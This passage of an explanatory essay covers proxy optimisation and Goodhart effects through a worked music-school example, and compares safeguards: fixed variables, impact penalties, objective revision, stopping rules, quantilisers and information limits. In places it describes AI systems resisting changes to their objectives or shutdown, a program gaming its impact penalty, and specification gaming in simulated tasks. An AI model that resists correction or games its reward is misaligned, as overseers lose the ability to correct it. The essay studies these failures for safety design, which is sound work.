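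However, Dantzig's method could only print a list, which he could reject before eating anything. The example also suggests that correcting an objective is harder than noticing that it is wrong. Each time he ruled out one absurd food, the calculation found another, because his objective still left out most of what makes a diet tolerable. He eventually ignored the answer, which is much harder to do when the system is already running the police or the economy. One person replied to the critic that Christiano's story applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, so there is no real precedent. They also counted existing concerns about unfair algorithms as early evidence of the problem.

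Clarke lists five reasons why people might fail to act in time:

- Companies and governments that give up a useful proxy fall behind those that keep it.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
- The measured results look good, so it is unclear whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves oppose changes that would lower their scores.

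Competition and lobbying don't require advanced AI, since they have already delayed action on climate change. Opposition from the AI systems themselves does require it, and Clarke expects this opposition to be more dangerous from AI with general abilities than from AI that performs one short task at a time. In a comment on Clarke's post, Rohin Shah considered dependence and opposition the most important of the five.

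A milder example is CompStat, a system that police forces in the United States used to track crime and decide promotions. Clarke reports that it made cities much safer at first, but that officers later under-recorded crime and targeted people who resembled known offenders. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down by 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. People eventually discovered the manipulation, but Clarke suggests that it might be harder to detect in AI systems whose workings people can't follow.

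At the music school, if parents object only when their children are worse off than they were at the start, their warning comes when almost no music is left. A powerful optimiser could take the last few units very quickly.

Clarke points out that people may ignore slow harm, as they did with climate change. If the harm is too fast, the first clear warning may come too late to respond. Clarke is unsure which danger is greater with AI, but suspects faster change is worse because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed.

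## Safeguards that follow from the mechanism

The head of the music school does harm because her formula leaves out music, she controls how much time music gets, she can tell which transfers of time will raise her score, and she continues after the transfers have started to harm the pupils. A safeguard can interrupt the process at any of these points.

### Holding the unmeasured variables fixed

The most direct safeguard is to take away her control over the time given to music. She can then only reallocate time among the tested subjects, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 guarantees that this is harmless if the formula values those subjects as people do. She stops at the measured frontier, where true value is 16.69, compared with 17.32 for the best possible timetable.

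The pupils would have gained the missing 0.63 if she had moved some of music's ample time elsewhere. In a second school, which starts with 16 units of reading, 64 of mathematics and 20 of music, the same rule leads to a true value of 17.12, which is 0.20 below the best. But in a school that has already abolished music, the rule keeps it abolished, and the pupils stay 3.18 below the best.

Fixing a variable also blocks improvements to it. The factory owner who spent 20 on his workers' health would have raised that spending to 50 just to increase output, and a rule against any change would have stopped him. A rule that forbids only reductions avoids this problem.

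It is hard to hold something fixed if you can't measure it. One solution is to fix the resources it uses. A law can guarantee 60 units of music teaching even if nobody can grade the results. But the head teacher could still move every music lesson to Friday afternoon, when the pupils are tired, and the law doesn't protect anything it fails to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot leave alone a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

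### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty lowers a system's score for changing the world at all, which is meant to protect even the things that nobody has listed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) builds such a penalty from a baseline state, which counts as no impact, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it.

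The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system starts. But the world also changes without the system's involvement, and a system that loses points for every departure from the starting state has an incentive to prevent those changes too. For example, a head teacher under this penalty might stop parents from founding a choir.

Another baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a program that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. If the program had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase keeps counting as a deviation. The program can therefore collect its reward for rescuing the vase, then put it back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

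Their remedy is a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it alone incurs no penalty. Some effects of an action appear only later, so the penalty also has to compare how things would develop after the action with how they would develop after doing nothing.

Relative reachability measures deviation by how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world. By this measure, dismissing the music teachers would be a larger deviation than a timetable change that the head could reverse next term.

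A penalty on change can limit how much changes without protecting what matters. Suppose the head loses 0.1 points for each unit of teaching she moves. In the first school, she moves 21 units from music to reading, stopping when another unit of reading would add less than 0.1 to her score. True value rises to 17.24, more than if she had left music alone. In the second school, she takes nine of music's 20 units, and true value falls from 16.47 to 16.32. The penalty is the same for every subject, so it gives her no reason to take the time from mathematics instead. A penalty of 0.25 would prevent any change in either school.

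Readers of Armstrong's *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, a post about limiting how hard AI systems optimise, disagreed about what an impact penalty should measure. One pointed out that killing everyone and then shutting down might change the world less than leaving people alive. Another argued that the impact that matters is a change in people's ability to get what they want.

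*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concluded that the baseline, the measure of deviation and the strength of the penalty are hard to choose in practice. It described impact regularizers as promising, but found that the leading methods of the time left more fundamental problems unsolved.

### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other safeguard lets the robot affect everything but has people update its objective. At regular intervals, a person reviews what has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

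These reviews can't make a wasteful robot useful. In the proof of Proposition 3, the robot raises a measured attribute at a tiny rate ε and lowers an unmeasured one at the huge rate 1/ε. If ε is small enough, the loss outweighs the gain however soon the first review comes, so the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. A head teacher who acted like this robot would cancel every music lesson, leave the music teachers idle and add one minute of reading.

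The proof of Theorem 3 shows why small steps are safe if the robot is efficient, wasting nothing it takes, and the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes. Suppose every measured attribute has a sensitivity at least *g* higher than every unmeasured one. Moving a small amount *r* of resource to the measured attributes then changes true value by at least

*g* × *r* − (a constant) × *r*²

The second term accounts for how sensitivities change as resources move. When *r* is small enough, the first term is larger, so people gain.

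The ministry's formula is right at the start because it contains the music school's two most sensitive subjects. If the head moves time from music to reading, the formula remains right until music falls to 36 units. At that point, music matters as much as mathematics, and the ministry needs a new formula.

Proposition 4 guarantees improvement if the robot cannot leave the region where the current proxy is safe before the next review. The furthest it can move in that time is its top speed multiplied by the interval between reviews. Suppose the school is at the measured frontier, with 20, 20 and 60 units, and the ministry reviews its formula once a year. The formula is safe until the head has taken about 27 units from music. If she can move only ten units a year, the ministry can change the formula at two reviews before then. If she can move 60, music has nothing left by the first review, and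 the ministry would need to review the formula within about five months.

The safe region shrinks as the sensitivities become more equal, so near the best timetable the head has to move more slowly or the ministry review more often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also stress that the robot must not hinder people from changing its objective.

Improvement can stall if the ministry can measure too few subjects at once. Suppose it can test only one at a time and starts with reading. The head takes the extra time from mathematics until each has 20 units. The two subjects are now equally sensitive. Whichever one the ministry tests next, the head may take time from the other, which would do harm. The guaranteed true value therefore ends at 16.69, the same as if the head had never been allowed to change the time spent on music.

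Proposition 5 avoids this by combining revision with fixed variables. At each review, people put the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy and hold all the others fixed. The optimiser then moves resources to where they matter more. True value keeps rising until the whole budget is in use and every attribute has the same sensitivity, which is the best possible state if there are no increasing returns. In the music school, the first three rounds would be:

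| Subjects in the formula | Subject held fixed | Reading | Mathematics | Music | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 4 | 36 | 60 | 15.75 |
| Reading and music | Mathematics | 32 | 36 | 32 | 17.31 |
| Reading and mathematics | Music | 34 | 34 | 32 | 17.32 |
| Reading and music | Mathematics | 33 | 34 | 33 | 17.32 |

The first round achieves nearly all of the gain, but only because the ministry puts music into the formula.

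Neth objects that people would have to be able to measure every attribute, since any of them might become the most or least sensitive. If they could do that, it is unclear why they would need a proxy. Finding the sensitivities also requires measuring true value, and holding the other attributes fixed is hard if nobody can measure them. Neth also notes that the result relies on compactness, which excludes any true value function with a floor. This objection seems less serious, because the method works in the music school, where true value can't fall below zero.

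The first objection is weaker if measurement is expensive rather than impossible. A ministry that can't afford to inspect 20 subjects every year might still inspect two, a different pair each time. To choose the pair, it needs only a rough ranking, which it could get by asking parents which subjects they most want another hour of. It would still need to value the two subjects correctly against each other for the head to stop in the right place. The objection still fully applies to things that nobody can assess or has thought of.

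Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes help. Another technique from machine learning is to require a system to do well on several proxies at once, but he notes that the proxies may all omit the same thing.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, "chill optimization", in which people maximise the best proxy they have, stop as soon as true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know whether things are getting better or worse, but they don't need to measure every attribute or know how good things are. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a similar rule for training programs.

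A stopping rule can prevent harm and still miss most of the available improvement. In the first school, the rule works almost perfectly. If the head takes time from music first, true value peaks at 17.31 and she stops there. In the second school, music has only 20 units to begin with. After she has moved two of them to reading, true value begins to fall, and she stops at 16.49, barely above the 16.47 she started with. She never moves any of the 64 units of mathematics, although moving some of them to reading would have raised true value to 17.12.

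It can also react too late. True value changes very little near its peak, so a small decline is easy to miss. If officials notice only when true value has fallen by 0.5, music is already down to about 13 units. Delayed effects make this worse. If the pupils' losses take a year to appear and the head moves 20 units a year, she will have taken another 20 units from music by the time officials see the first sign of harm.

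Even if officials see a decline, they have to work out what caused it. Neth points out that optimising the proxy may be helping while a natural disaster or someone hostile makes things worse overall, in which case stopping would be a mistake. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and continue when optimising is doing harm. If families become richer and pay for private music lessons, for example, the pupils may do better each year while the school cuts music.

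Someone also has to be able to stop the optimiser. A government may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing measure, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth mentions some evidence of this resistance in current language models, though it is unclear how much is role-play. He still thinks making AI systems accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state of the world.

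A simpler rule is to use a satisficer, a system that aims for a good enough score, set in advance, instead of the highest one. If the ministry asked for a score of 11.55 and the head treated the tested subjects equally, she would stop at equal thirds, the best outcome for the pupils. But if a funding cut reduced the school's 100 units to 67, reaching the same target would leave almost nothing for music. A safe target therefore depends on the budget and on how much the unmeasured things need.

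### Choosing at random among good actions

A quantiliser ranks possible actions by their expected score and picks one at random from a top fraction *q*, instead of simply picking the highest-scoring action. The actions come from a base distribution, for example the actions people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. Jessica Taylor proposed the design, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described in *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015).

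No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if hidden costs can't be negative, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if people acted as usual. The limit is 10 times for a quantiliser that uses the top 10 per cent and 100 times for one that uses the top 1 per cent. Taylor proved that quantilisers are the best of the strategies that limit costs in this way.

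Suppose 1,000 ordinary head teachers each draw up a timetable, and the only two that abolish music score highest. A maximiser would choose one of those two. A quantiliser that picks at random from the best ten has a 20 per cent chance of abolishing music. The chance falls to 2 per cent if it picks from the best 100, and to 0.2 per cent if it picks from all 1,000.

This protection depends on harmful actions being rare in the base distribution. If 100 of the 1,000 head teachers cut music heavily and get the 100 highest scores, a quantiliser that picks from the best 100 will always cut music heavily. Many schools might make such cuts under strong pressure for results. Quantilisers therefore protect better against bizarre plans than against common forms of extraction.

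Repetition also weakens the protection. If a quantiliser draws up a new timetable every term and has an independent 2 per cent chance of abolishing music each time, it has about a 45 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 30 terms. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. However, quantilisers may avoid one weakness of satisficers, which is that a satisficer could reach its target by building a maximiser. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if people rarely would.

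Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true performance as the measured reward plus an unknown hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part isn't too bad on average when people demonstrate the task. Under these assumptions, a quantiliser has the best guarantee if the hidden part has an upper limit but no lower one, as with the essential variable in the earlier logarithmic example. If the hidden part has only a lower limit, either imitating people or maximising the measured reward has a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

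Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks:

| Task | Measured reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to a finishing line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill, away from the line |
| Make a one-legged robot travel forwards | Forward lean | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Play pinball without a trapping trick | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

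The quantilisers had a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. One quantiliser, using the top 1 per cent of demonstrations, also did much better than simple imitation with the one-legged robot, but in the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory guaranteed their performance only in pinball. The failures in these tasks came from poor measures, so the tests provide little evidence about competition for resources.

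Armstrong calls quantilisers and similar designs partial maximisers, and his main objection is that nobody knows how to set *q*. When *q* is near zero, a quantiliser behaves like a maximiser, and when it is near one, the quantiliser behaves much as people already do. In between, its performance depends on the true values that designers could not write down. A setting that works well in one possible world may be disastrous in another, and designers may not know which one they are in.

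He sees the same problem in making an AI system pessimistic, so that it avoids anything unfamiliar. If the system finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, the cautious choice depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

### Limiting what a system can find out

An optimiser can also do less harm if it can't identify the most harmful choices. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), a working paper by economists at MIT and Northwestern, analyses this in a model of medical treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. An AI system chooses whom to treat, but the designer doesn't know whether its objective is the same as hers or the opposite. She can fix the share of patients it treats and limit the information it receives.

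In one example, 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment. If the designer fixes the treatment rate at 4/9 and gives the AI unlimited information, a well-intentioned system treats exactly the patients who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A hostile system treats only patients who wouldn't, for a payoff of −4/9. Without the fixed rate, the hostile system could treat every patient who wouldn't benefit, or 5/9 of all patients. Fudenberg and Liang prove that if information is unlimited, changing the rate always trades best-case gains for equal worst-case losses.

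Limiting the AI's information improves this trade-off. Suppose the AI can identify patients who are certain to benefit but can never identify a patient with less than a one-in-three chance, and the designer fixes the treatment rate at 1/6. A well-intentioned system treats patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A hostile system treats the least suitable patients it can identify, but a third of them benefit, so its payoff is only −1/18. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, but the best-case payoff has fallen from 4/9 to 1/6.

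The best limits on information are one-sided. If most patients in a group wouldn't benefit, the designer should allow any information that identifies those who would, and restrict information that identifies those who wouldn't. If most would benefit, she should do the reverse. A cautious designer should rely on the AI only for groups whose chance of benefit is close to one half. In an example with three age groups, the chances of benefit are 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. As the designer becomes more cautious, she stops letting the AI decide for the 1/10 group first, then the 7/10 group, and finally the 4/9 group.

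A system with an incomplete objective is only partly aligned, so it fits neither of the two kinds in this model. The head of the music school doesn't want to harm her pupils, and she cuts music only when doing so raises her score. Fudenberg and Liang leave such systems to future work. Their worst case is therefore more pessimistic than extraction requires. Limiting information might not stop extraction either, because a system needs to know very little about music to take hours away from it. The designer also has to know how much the permitted information could reveal, which is difficult if a capable system can infer things from it that she can't.

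### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | What people need to know | What they give up | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding unmeasured variables fixed | What to protect and which resources it uses | Gains from moving resources out of well-supplied variables | Harm to anything not on the list |
| Impact penalty | A suitable baseline, measure and strength | Large changes that would help | Small changes to something already scarce |
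| Revising the objective | Which attributes currently matter most and least | Little, if reviews are frequent and accurate | Optimisers that are too fast, wasteful or hard to correct |
| Stopping when things get worse | Whether true value is falling, and why | Gains that would have come later | Late detection, or failure to stop |
| Quantiliser | How people usually act and how often that does hidden harm | The highest-scoring plans | Common kinds of extraction, and repeated choices |
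| Limits on information and decision rates | How revealing each input could be | Some of a well-intentioned system's accuracy | Harm within the limits |

The two music schools show how much the value forgone depends on the starting point. These figures are based on the assumptions that the head takes time from music first whenever she can and that officials notice any decline at once.

| | True value in the first school (music starts with 60) | True value in the second school (music starts with 20) |
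|---|---|---|
| Start | 15.75 | 16.47 |
| No safeguard | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Music held fixed | 16.69 | 17.12 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per unit moved | 17.24 | 16.32 |
| Stopping at the first decline | 17.31 | 16.49 |
| Revising the formula and holding the rest fixed | 17.32 | 17.32 |

A ministry that can't measure music well enough to revise its formula could still choose a safeguard by judging roughly whether music has more time than it needs. Stopping at the first decline is much better than holding music fixed if music has time to spare, but worse if music is already short of time. A ministry that doesn't know would be safer holding music fixed, because this can't leave pupils worse off than at the start, provided that the formula weights reading and mathematics correctly.
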